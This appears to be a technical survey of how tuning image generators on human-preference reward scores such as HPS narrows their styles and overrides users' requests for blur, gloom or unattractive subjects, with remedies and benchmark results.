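$$R(x,c) = e_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot e_{\text{text}}(c)$$

The prompt is in the formula, but that doesn't guarantee it much influence. Let $m$ be the average text embedding over all prompts, and $d(c)$ the difference between one prompt's embedding and that average. Then

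$$R(x,c) = e_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot m + e_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot d(c)$$

The first term depends only on the picture, so it works like the LAION score, and a generator can raise it by giving every picture the same features. Only the second term depends on the prompt, and nothing in the training forces the first term to be small. Both images in a comparison come from the same prompt, so when both fit it reasonably well, people probably choose the better-looking one.

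Chen and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asked for minimalism and the generator made an oily, over-rendered picture. The picture scored high, though a person would mark it down for its style. They also found that adding the word "realistic" to a glossy picture's prompt lowered the picture's score, so the scoring model can distinguish glossy from realistic, even though this doesn't show with an ordinary prompt.

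HPS still predicts human preferences better than plain CLIP does. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores against two collections of human choices. HPS matched the human choices 72.88% of the time, compared with 60.30% for CLIP.

### Adding chance to a deterministic generator

Reinforcement learning needs a generator that tries different things from the same starting point. A flow matching model normally doesn't, because once it has the starting noise it calculates the rest of the path exactly. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two methods from 2025, both get around this by adding fresh noise at each step. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, give the Flow-GRPO step, which in slightly tidied notation is

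$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (a finished picture), and $v_\theta$ is the direction the network computes. $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ inside the brackets compensates for the added noise, so the untuned model produces the same distribution of pictures as it would without that noise.

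Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve centred on a point that the network computes. The training program can therefore calculate how probable each step was and adjust the network to make it more or less likely. The rest is GRPO as described earlier. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in their survey of this work, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, that Flow-GRPO gives every step of a path the same credit, even though the early steps fix the composition and the late ones only refine details.

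Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with both methods for 300 steps, with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. For Flow-GRPO, they used settings that had been stable with PickScore, so settings chosen for HPS-v2.1 might have given a somewhat different result.

### What DivGenBench measures

The tuned generator converges on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs, such as images in a single style or with overexposed lighting, even when prompts ask for something else. Chen and colleagues coined the term "preference mode collapse" for this and class it as a kind of reward hacking, in which a generator gets high scores by exploiting faults in the reward model. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has a separate metric for each of its four groups of 800 prompts.

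The identity prompts ask for portraits and combine three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 features, such as arched eyebrows. A face recognition network, ArcFace, turns each face into 512 numbers, and the metric is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. A high value means the portraits look like the same person, so lower is better.

For style, the prompts combine 27 art styles from WikiArt with ordinary subjects, for example a silver fire hydrant in the Rococo style. The metric uses a network that describes artistic style and a large set of WikiArt paintings. For each generated picture, a program finds the painting closest in style, then counts how many different paintings come up. If the generator always paints the same way, the same few paintings come up again and again. From the count, the program estimates the fraction of the set that an unlimited number of pictures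 would reach, and divides it by the same estimate for real paintings:

$$\text{style coverage} = \frac{\text{fraction reached by generated pictures}}{\text{fraction reached by real paintings}}$$

Untuned FLUX scores 0.179, which means its pictures cover about 18% as much of WikiArt as real paintings do. The metric doesn't measure whether a picture matches the style named in its prompt, so a generator that produced Pointillism for every Baroque prompt and Baroque for every Pointillism prompt would not score any lower.

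The layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats on a white background. An object detector draws a box around each object. For two pictures $i$ and $p$ of the same prompt, a program pairs up their boxes to overlap as much as possible and computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{total overlap of paired boxes}}{\max(n_i, n_p)}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of objects found, and the overlap of two boxes is their shared area divided by the area they cover together. The metric is 1 minus the average similarity. It has an odd side effect. If one picture has two boats and the next has five, at least three boxes have no partner and the similarity falls, so a generator that can't count looks more varied.

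The tone prompts use 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness, such as "dimly lit". The metric, photographic variance, is the sum of three standard deviations, which measure how much mean saturation, mean brightness and contrast vary from picture to picture.

Only the layout metric compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other three compare pictures made from different explicit requests, so they don't measure how much pictures from a single prompt vary.

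### Higher scores and fewer styles

| | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

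Flow-GRPO raised the preference score by 18%, but style coverage fell by 75%, photographic variance fell by 59%, and faces and layouts became more alike. DanceGRPO achieved nearly nine tenths of that gain while losing only 27% of style coverage and 37% of photographic variance. Because the algorithms differ, the comparison doesn't show how either one's losses grow as its score rises, but it suggests that the last part of the gain caused a disproportionate share of the losses.

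Most of the other measures that Chen and colleagues report did not improve. Under Flow-GRPO, PickScore barely changed (0.240 before, 0.239 after) and a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.417 to 5.888. ImageReward, another score trained on human choices, rose slightly. GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. The run therefore shows overoptimization as well as mode collapse, since pictures that ignore a named style or a requested number of objects suggest that the score gives the prompt too little weight.

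People also noticed the loss. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose which of five generators best reflected the requested variety. Random guessing would give each generator about 20% of the choices. For style, Flow-GRPO got 8.6% and untuned FLUX got 18.2%. For tone, Flow-GRPO got 7.7%, DanceGRPO got 10.3% and untuned FLUX got 26.7%.

Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark, retrained the competing methods and proposed D²-Align, the method that wins, so the ranking needs to be tested by another group. The finding that Flow-GRPO narrows the range of FLUX's images is better supported, because other researchers have found related losses with other measures. *Pave-GRPO* (2026) tuned FLUX with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2, where the score rose from 30.65 to 34.63 (on a scale 100 times larger) and the CLIP measure of prompt matching fell from 39.01 to 37.54. ImageReward rose clearly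 in that run, from 1.05 to 1.24, so the overoptimization was milder.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, measured how much pictures from the same prompt vary, which DivGenBench mostly leaves out, though their reward was PickScore. They generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts and compared them using DINO, an image recognition network. One of their measures, the Vendi score, estimates how many completely different pictures would be as varied as the actual set. It fell from about 5.1 for untuned FLUX to 2.8 after Flow-GRPO.

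### Is collapse inevitable?

SRPO, another preference-tuning method, doesn't fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues trained it on the same score, HPS-v2.1, yet style coverage rose from 0.179 to 0.234. Faces and layouts also became slightly more varied, and only photographic variance fell. But the HPS-v2.1 score itself fell from 0.310 to 0.296, so SRPO can't show that raising the score is harmless. It does show that preference tuning can change a generator noticeably without narrowing its styles, since its aesthetic predictor score rose from 6.417 to 6.614, more than in any other run with HPS-v2.1 alone.

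The amount of training may matter more than the method. SRPO ran for its recommended 20 steps and the two GRPO methods for 300. The steps aren't equivalent, because SRPO follows the gradient of the score and can move further in each one, but a simple model shows why stopping early should help. Liu and colleagues, in *DiverseGRPO*, treat the generator as a mixture of visual modes, such as styles or compositions. Mode $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, and under reward maximization the shares change as

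$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

Modes with above-average reward grow and the others shrink, until only the mode with the highest reward is left. The paper takes this end state as the explanation of collapse. But the equation also has an exact solution for every moment before the end:

$$w_k(t) = \frac{w_k(0)\, e^{\bar r_k t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\, e^{\bar r_j t}}$$

This has the same form as the KL optimum, with training time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$, so in this model stopping at time $t$ gives the same mixture as training to completion with a KL penalty of weight $1/t$. Maximizing a fixed score without ever stopping inevitably leads to collapse, but a developer can choose how much variety to give up by stopping sooner or changing the score.

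### A stronger KL penalty

The most familiar remedy is to raise the weight of the KL penalty. This worked well in the *Flow-GRPO* experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but less well when Tan and colleagues tried it with FLUX. Flow-GRPO without a penalty raised PickScore from 0.226 to 0.243 and reduced the average DINO distance between pictures of the same prompt from 0.70 to 0.54. With a penalty, PickScore reached only 0.233 and the distance was 0.61, so the penalty removed more than half of the PickScore gain while preventing less than half of the drop in distance. Longer training might have improved the result, since the Stable Diffusion run needed extra steps to catch up, but it would have required more computing time.

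*DiverseGRPO* offers an explanation of why the penalty is inefficient. For a flow model with added noise, the KL divergence of a single step is

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,|\Delta t|}$$

where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the points at which the tuned model and the reference model centre their bell curves. The noise strength $\sigma_t$ is greatest in the early steps, so a shift of a given size costs least there. Those are the steps that settle the composition. Liu and colleagues generated pictures that shared part of their paths and found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. The penalty is weak where variety is at stake and strong where the model is only refining details. They therefore drop the divisor $\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|$ for the first few steps and remove the penalty altogether from the later ones.

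*GARDO* (2025) also applies the penalty selectively, mainly to pictures with high but uncertain rewards. It estimates the uncertainty using several other reward models, and it updates the reference model during training. Training was as fast as with no penalty, and the method still reduced reward hacking.

Another standard remedy is to reward entropy, a measure of the randomness in a model's choices. Developers of language models often use it to preserve variety, but it does almost nothing in flow models. Tan and colleagues show that the noise schedule fixes the entropy of each step in a flow model. Training moves the centre of the bell curve that each step samples from but doesn't change its width, so entropy stays constant while the finished pictures converge. When they added the usual entropy term, the DINO distance was 0.53, no better than Flow-GRPO without it.

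### Adding a CLIP score

If the problem is that HPS-v2.1 gives the prompt too little weight, adding a second reward for matching the prompt might help. DanceGRPO recommends combining HPS-v2.1 with a CLIP score, and Chen and colleagues repeated all of their runs with this combination.

Adding the CLIP score as a second reward helped Flow-GRPO a good deal. Style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044, photographic variance was 0.316 instead of 0.168, and GenEval recovered to 0.636. However, the gain in HPS-v2.1 was about two fifths smaller, with a final score of 0.343, and style coverage was still well below that of untuned FLUX. For DanceGRPO the results were mixed. Photographic variance improved from 0.259 to 0.344, but style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108. Even the CLIP score was slightly lower than in the run that didn't reward it (0.286 against 0.293), which suggests that the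 two rewards were poorly balanced.

The CLIP and HPS rewards partly conflict, and finding a good balance takes repeated trials. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.27% and its HPS fell by 2.78%. A better training method can reduce the conflict. In *Pave-GRPO*, FLUX trained on HPS-v2 plus CLIP with a method called DiffusionNFT scored 34.46 on HPS-v2, nearly as high as with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2 alone. Its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, ended slightly above the untuned model's.

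That helps users who name a style but does little for those who don't, because CLIP, like HPS, scores one picture at a time.

### D²-Align's correction vector

D²-Align, short for directional decoupling alignment, is the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. It keeps HPS-v2.1 but shifts the text embedding of every prompt in a learned direction before computing the score. The method starts from the prompt's embedding $e_{\text{text}}$ and a vector $b$, and forms two shifted versions:

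$$e_+ = \text{normalize}(e_{\text{text}} + b), \qquad e_- = \text{normalize}(e_{\text{text}} - b)$$

It then moves from $e_-$ towards $e_+$ and beyond it, with $\omega = 1.5$:

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

The corrected reward is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and $\tilde e$. Training has two stages. In the first, the generator stays fixed for 3,000 steps while the program adjusts $b$ to maximize the corrected reward of the generator's pictures. In the second, $b$ stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

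When $b$ is small, normalizing changes little, and $\tilde e$ is approximately $e_{\text{text}} + 2b$. This shift is the same for every prompt, so it changes the part of the score that all prompts share. A general preference for glossy images would be in that part.

Chen and colleagues describe $b$ as a correction for the reward model's bias, but the first stage uses no information about what people consider biased. It only finds a direction that raises the scores of pictures from the untuned generator. The vector may therefore point towards whatever those pictures have in common, and the second stage would then reward the tuned generator for keeping those shared features. If so, D²-Align works partly by keeping the tuned generator close to the untuned one, as a KL penalty does, but in the reward model's embedding space.

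In the main comparison, D²-Align raised HPS-v2.1 to 0.343 and was more varied than untuned FLUX on all four metrics, although GenEval fell slightly, from 0.663 to 0.636. The difference in training makes this hard to compare with the GRPO runs. A cleaner test put the finished vector into DanceGRPO's reward and left the rest of its training unchanged:

| | HPS-v2.1 | Style coverage | Photographic variance | GenEval |
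|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| DanceGRPO with the vector | 0.319 | 0.205 | 0.437 | 0.641 |

The vector prevented the collapse but also removed more than four fifths of the gain in HPS-v2.1. That loss doesn't matter if that part of the gain was only a reward for gloss, and the higher aesthetic score (6.353, compared with 6.068 without the vector) supports this view. The model tuned with the vector also ended up close to untuned FLUX on most measures, so part of the explanation may be that training changed it less.

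In a blind comparison on 100 ordinary prompts, 20 evaluators chose D²-Align's picture from a set of five 48.2% of the time. This is the best evidence that the corrected reward improves the pictures as well as protecting their variety, though it comes from the method's developers.

### Rewarding variety directly

Unlike the remedies so far, which score each picture alone, *DiverseGRPO* gives each picture a bonus that depends on the others made for the same prompt. It sorts the group of pictures into clusters by visual similarity, and a picture in a cluster of size $n$, out of $N$ pictures, gets a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n}$. If 20 of 24 pictures show an elephant from the front and four show it from the side, this factor is $\sqrt{24/20} \approx 1.1$ for the front views and $\sqrt{24/4} \approx 2.4$ for the side views. With PickScore as the reward, the bonus and the modified penalty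 together made FLUX's pictures 13.9% more different from one another than plain Flow-GRPO did, at almost the same PickScore. Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the plain run because it slowed training too much, so their comparison doesn't show how much better the bonus is than a well-chosen penalty.

Tan and colleagues add a bonus at each denoising step. A perceptual encoder, a network that describes what a picture looks like, processes both the point the generator expected to reach and the point it reached after the random noise. The further apart they are in the encoder's description, the larger the bonus, so the generator earns more when chance leads to a visibly different picture. The weight of the bonus sets the balance:

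| FLUX tuned on PickScore | PickScore | DINO distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Bonus, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Bonus, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

At the lower weight, the model kept about 80% of the gain in PickScore and lost a quarter as much variety as Flow-GRPO. At the higher weight, it kept about half of the gain and was more varied than untuned FLUX. At both weights, it kept more of the gain and more variety than with the KL penalty, and the extra computation added only about 1% to training time. These runs used the encoder from PickScore, which is a version of CLIP. A Vendi score computed with CLIP rose much more, from 2.61 for untuned FLUX to 6.73 at the higher weight, probably because it closely resembles what training rewarded,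 so the DINO figures are more trustworthy.

A generator can also exploit a bonus for variety. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) points out that when the objective is $\lambda$ times the total reward plus $\mu$ times diversity, one extra unit of diversity makes up for a loss of $\mu/\lambda$ in reward. A set with a few bad but unusual pictures can then beat a set of good ones. Clark and colleagues had already run into this problem when they rewarded visual distance and got overly stylized animals. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead finds the highest score in a set of pictures for each target style or quality and adds up those scores. A set does well if it contains one good picture of each kind, and difference itself earns no reward, but somebody has to list the kinds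 in advance.

*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same reward but changes which pictures are used in training. A style that makes up 1% of a generator's output appears in only about one in five groups of 24 pictures, and it gets no direct reinforcement from the other groups. RefMix therefore uses the untuned model to start 18 of every 24 pictures. That model sets the composition in roughly the first tenth of the steps, and the tuned model finishes the picture. Pictures generated for users also start with the untuned model.

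With PickScore as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5, RefMix kept the score within 0.3% and increased the DINO distance by 5% to 18%, depending on the training method. Much of this increase seems to come from how the finished system generates pictures. When Kim and colleagues stopped using the untuned model for the first steps after training, the RefMix model had about the same PickScore as the ordinary one (22.42 versus 22.41) and was slightly less varied (0.085 versus 0.093). For taste scores, then, the easiest remedy may be to use the untuned model for the first few steps of generating each picture, which needs no new training but lowers the reward somewhat.

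### The same score on Janus-Pro

The showy finish that FLUX develops when trained on HPS probably comes from the score rather than from FLUX, because Janus-Pro, which shares neither FLUX's architecture nor its noise schedule, develops a similar finish. Janus-Pro generates a picture as a sequence of codes, as a language model generates a sentence, and comes in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained it on HPS in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. The pictures developed vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and many became oversaturated and unrealistic. HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while two measures of whether the picture contained what the prompt described fell. For the smaller version, the measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

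Adding a reward from an object detector made training steadier but didn't fix the oversaturation. Training on the detector reward alone produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, so a score for prompt matching also produces its own default look.

The damage depended on how good the generator already was. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges pictures for prompts that need some general knowledge, HPS training raised every rating for the smaller model, including consistency with the prompt (from 0.242 to 0.296) and realism (from 0.355 to 0.452). For the larger model, consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and only the aesthetic rating rose. A weak generator can apparently gain a lot from a crude score before the score's faults begin to matter. A stronger one has less to learn from it, which is a reason to expect more trouble as generators improve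 and preference scores stay the same.

All of the rewards that Hong and colleagues tried also let through structural mistakes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had a visible flaw. HPS scored the picture without the flaw higher in 108 pairs, about as many as guessing would. LAION's Aesthetic Score did so in only 84, so it favoured the flawed picture more often than not. ImageReward did best of the existing scores, with 133.

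They then built ArtifactReward, a reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search using about 200 example pictures found the wording of the question. ArtifactReward got 161 of the 202 pairs right, but it may do less well elsewhere because the search examples were of the same kind as the test pairs. When they added it to HPS in training, the larger model's realism on WISE rose to 0.661, compared with 0.547 for the untuned model, and its aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582 as the colours became less intense.

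One version of the question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting and blending errors and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. But the model is given the picture without the user's prompt, so it can't check whether harsh lighting or a distorted face is a mistake or what the user asked for.

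## Prompts that ask for blur, sadness or ugliness

Users sometimes want images that most people would rate poorly, such as one with motion blur, an anti-war poster in muddy colours or a portrait of someone in despair. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether image generators and aesthetic reward models respect such requests. It argues that tuning generators towards a general standard of beauty overrides what individual users ask for.

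### How the test works

An earlier version of the paper, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), describes how Guo and colleagues took 300 random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. For each caption, they drew two to four qualities that raters usually mark down. The qualities came from the rating guidelines of *VisionReward* (2024), an aesthetic reward model built from separate questions about a picture's colours, lighting, detail and so on. The low end of its scales includes blurry pictures, dark or ugly colours, fragmented details, empty compositions and negative emotions. Qwen3-VL-235B, a language model that also handles images, then rewrote the caption to ask for the chosen qualities. A request for a cat might become one for a blurry, noisy, distorted cat.

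Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. For each pair, Qwen chose the picture that better fitted the rewritten caption, or called a tie. To check these choices, Guo and colleagues had 18 people label ten examples each, from a set of 40. Qwen's agreement with the people's average answer was 0.80 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With ties removed, Qwen matched the people 92% of the time.

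That is good agreement from a small sample. The researchers left out images that might upset people, so the check provides little evidence about requests for grief or horror. Qwen was also judging requests it had written. Judgments from a second language model, GPT-5-Chat, matched Qwen's on 85% of the pairs, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks.

### Which picture the scores favoured

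Guo and colleagues gave each aesthetic reward model the rewritten caption and both pictures, and counted how often it scored Qwen's choice higher. They also tested CLIP and BLIP, two models that match images to text and have no training on human preferences. Several of the reward models started from one of these two.

| Model | Whose choices it learned from | Agreed with Qwen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
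| BLIP | Nobody's | 97% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | Nobody's | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Users | 85% | 0.71 |
| HPS, first version | Users | 84% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Annotators | 71% | 0.58 |
| HPS-v2.1 | Annotators | 57% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 38% | 0.39 |

The percentages need careful reading because the picture from the rewritten caption was nearly always the right answer. Judging from CLIP's accuracy and F1 score (a related measure), that picture was right in roughly nine pairs out of ten or more, so a scorer that always chose it would do about as well as CLIP. The last column, AUROC, corrects for this by measuring how well a scorer separates the pairs where the rewritten caption's picture fits better from those where it doesn't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. BLIP still comes first on this measure and HPSv3 last.

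HPSv3's 38% means that in most pairs it gave the higher score to the picture that didn't match the request, and this has no similarly benign explanation. BLIP's result suggests that the rewritten captions weren't too complicated for a small model to follow.

The older scores show that training on human choices doesn't have to produce this bias. The two best ones, PickScore and the first HPS, learned from choices made by users of an image generator. The others learned mainly from annotators, who judged pictures for prompts that other people had written. Someone who asked for a gloomy picture knows the gloomy one is right, while an annotator may just pick the nicer of the two. This explanation is a hypothesis, because there are only six scores and they also differ in architecture and training data. The older scores have other faults. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimizing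 pictures for HPS or ImageReward turned diverse groups of people into White people.

### How HPSv3 selected its raters

HPSv3 is the successor to HPS-v2.1, the score used to tune FLUX in the last section. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report in *HPSv3* that the new score predicts 76.9% of the choices in its own test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore. Although HPSv3 was the best predictor of ordinary choices, it did worst when the prompt asked for something unpopular.

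One possible reason is the way Ma and colleagues selected raters. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used annotators without special training in art and set no fixed standard for their answers. For HPSv3, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs of pictures and reached 80% agreement. Candidates then had to match the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 accepted raters judged each new pair, and training used only pairs where confidence in the winner was at least 95%.

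Both steps remove disagreement. A candidate who agrees with the artists' verdict on 90% of pairs passes the entrance test about 96% of the time, but one who agrees on 70% passes only 24% of the time. The test doesn't distinguish careless raters from attentive ones with different taste. If 80% agreement means that a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the test more than a third of the time.

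The confidence filter has a larger effect. Suppose nine people judge each pair of pictures and the filter keeps the pair if at least eight agree. (In one example from Ma and colleagues, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98.) The filter would keep about 77% of pairs in which 90% of people prefer one picture, but only about 7% of pairs in which 60% do.

The filter also makes mild preferences look strong. When people are split 60 to 40, the majority's favourite wins in about 95% of the pairs that pass the filter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, while a 95% preference corresponds to about 2.9. A score fitted to such pairs alone would exaggerate the gap about sevenfold. For a generator choosing between those two kinds of picture, this has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty by that factor.

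Ma and colleagues had a good reason to filter out inconsistent labels, which can come from inattention. They also designed HPSv3 to represent uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single score. But the filter removes many of the examples HPSv3 could have used to learn where people disagree. They list as a limitation that raters often failed to agree on subjective or ambiguous cases.

The filter is only a plausible cause of the 38%, because it covered 652,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs, and a third of the total were choices by users of Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney. The instruction to raters not to judge a picture only by how well it matched its text may also matter. The training set also mixed pictures from early generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, with newer ones and with carefully selected photographs. In that mix, blur and distortion are probably almost always failures,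 so HPSv3 had little chance to learn that someone might ask for them.

Ma and colleagues trained versions of HPSv3 on three older datasets, including PickScore's. Testing those versions on the 300 rewritten captions could separate the effect of the data from that of the model. If they did much better than HPSv3 itself, the newer data would be at fault.

### Generators that tidy up the picture

Guo and colleagues counted a success for a generator when Qwen judged that the picture made from the rewritten caption fitted that caption better than the ordinary picture did. They counted ties as failures. The last two columns below give average HPSv3 scores, always computed with the original caption, so a large drop means that the generator made less conventionally attractive pictures.

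| Generator | Success | HPSv3, ordinary picture | HPSv3, picture from rewritten caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| SDXL | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is FLUX after DanceGRPO training on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its attempt at the requested picture was no closer to the request than its ordinary output. Its HPSv3 score fell by only 1.1 points, so the requests barely affected how polished its pictures looked. FLUX.1-dev, which is probably already tuned for looks to some degree, failed in the same way 44% of the time. Both models received the same 300 captions, and the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance.

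The model tuned on PickScore lost only two percentage points, well within chance. This is consistent with the results for the scores themselves, as PickScore usually rated the requested picture higher and HPS-v2.1 did so only slightly more often than not. Tuning on a score that gives higher ratings to pictures that follow unusual requests may do less damage to a generator's ability to follow them. Two generators are too few to establish this, especially since they differed in training method and starting point. The success measure is also generous, because it counts any advantage, however small. The model tuned on PickScore passed almost as often as before, but its pictures for the rewritten captions scored four points higher on HPSv3, so they had become noticeably prettier.

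Nano Banana, a closed generator from Google, followed nearly every request. Its ordinary pictures scored about as high as FLUX's, so it could make bad pictures on request and still make good ones. FLUX.1 Krea, a differently tuned relative of FLUX, also did well, following 78% of requests.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the tuned generators merely lacked a good starting point by giving DanceFlux successful pictures from Nano Banana and having it redraw them from the same rewritten captions. DanceFlux cleaned up the pictures, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.1 points on average. FLUX.1 Krea also cleaned them up, but less, raising the scores by 2.2 points.

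### Angry, sad and unattractive faces

Blur and distortion are often real defects, so penalizing them might just be a reasonable precaution. Emotion is a fairer test, since an angry face is not a defect. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people and then edit them to show anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as possible. They gave each scoring model a prompt describing the negative emotion and had it choose between the happy picture and the edited one.

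| | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS-v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 picked the angry face 19% of the time and the happy one 81%. In one example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, the happy version scored 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the frightened one 10.6.

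The happy picture was always the original and the negative one was always an edit, so HPSv3's scores may partly reflect traces of editing. Starting with angry faces and editing them to look happy would show how much the editing affected the scores. Editing probably doesn't explain the whole result, since DanceFlux showed a similar pattern when it generated faces itself. BLIP gave DanceFlux's pictures 0.61 for matching a request for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness. FLUX.1-dev's pictures got about 0.5 for all four.

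*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports the same kind of override without any training of the generator. The study used ReNO, which searches for starting noise that leads to a higher score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", the score was HPS-v2.1, and a separate network estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, the average estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps of the search. Before the search, PixArt-α had followed the prompt well, so the score must have caused the change.

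They also tested whether the bias begins with the raters. In a study with 47 participants, people ranked faces that they believed were all generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants ranked faces higher if they found them more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. This difference is better evidence than a comparison of finished scores, because only the wording differed between the two groups. It also fits the result for ImageReward, which had the weakest link between attractiveness and score of the five preference models that Mannering and colleagues tested. ImageReward's instructions stressed fidelity and matching the text.

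Part of this bias is easy to remove. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness and subtracted its typical contribution from the score. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction handles only one trait, which somebody must first name and measure, and covering everything a user might ask for would take many such corrections.

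### Photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored real works, including 2,928 photographs they had chosen because the photographers deliberately used blur, darkness or distortion. According to their project page, these photographs ranked below the average output of many generators on HPSv3. The low scores confirm that HPSv3 penalizes these qualities even in skilled work, but they are weak evidence of how it scores photography in general, because the team selected photographs with unpopular qualities.

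About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of artworks rated by many people, scored an average of 5.86. Ma and colleagues report averages of 5.31 for Stable Diffusion 3, 8.19 for Hunyuan and 10.43 for FLUX.1-dev. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, an early Fauvist work with deliberately unnatural colours, scored 1.73, although the prompt named the style.

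The low score for *The Scream* is close to HPSv3's average for all the paintings, so the picture's despair doesn't seem to have lowered it. HPSv3 gives paintings low scores generally, possibly because it trained mainly on generated pictures and photographs, with few if any museum paintings. The prompts may also have contributed, since those for the individually scored works were plain descriptions by Qwen, unlike the prompts that users write.

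Comparing scores across prompts is also unreliable. HPSv3 was trained on pairs of pictures with the same prompt, so only score differences within a prompt have a clear meaning. A stronger test would generate a picture from the same description used for *The Scream* and compare the two scores.

Even so, the low scores could matter in practice, because tuning a generator on HPSv3 rewards it for avoiding anything that looks like these paintings when a more polished picture is available. Other scores would discourage different paintings. The LAION score rates abstract art low, but Ma and colleagues found that it strongly favours oil paintings. They retrained it before using it to select photographs for their dataset.

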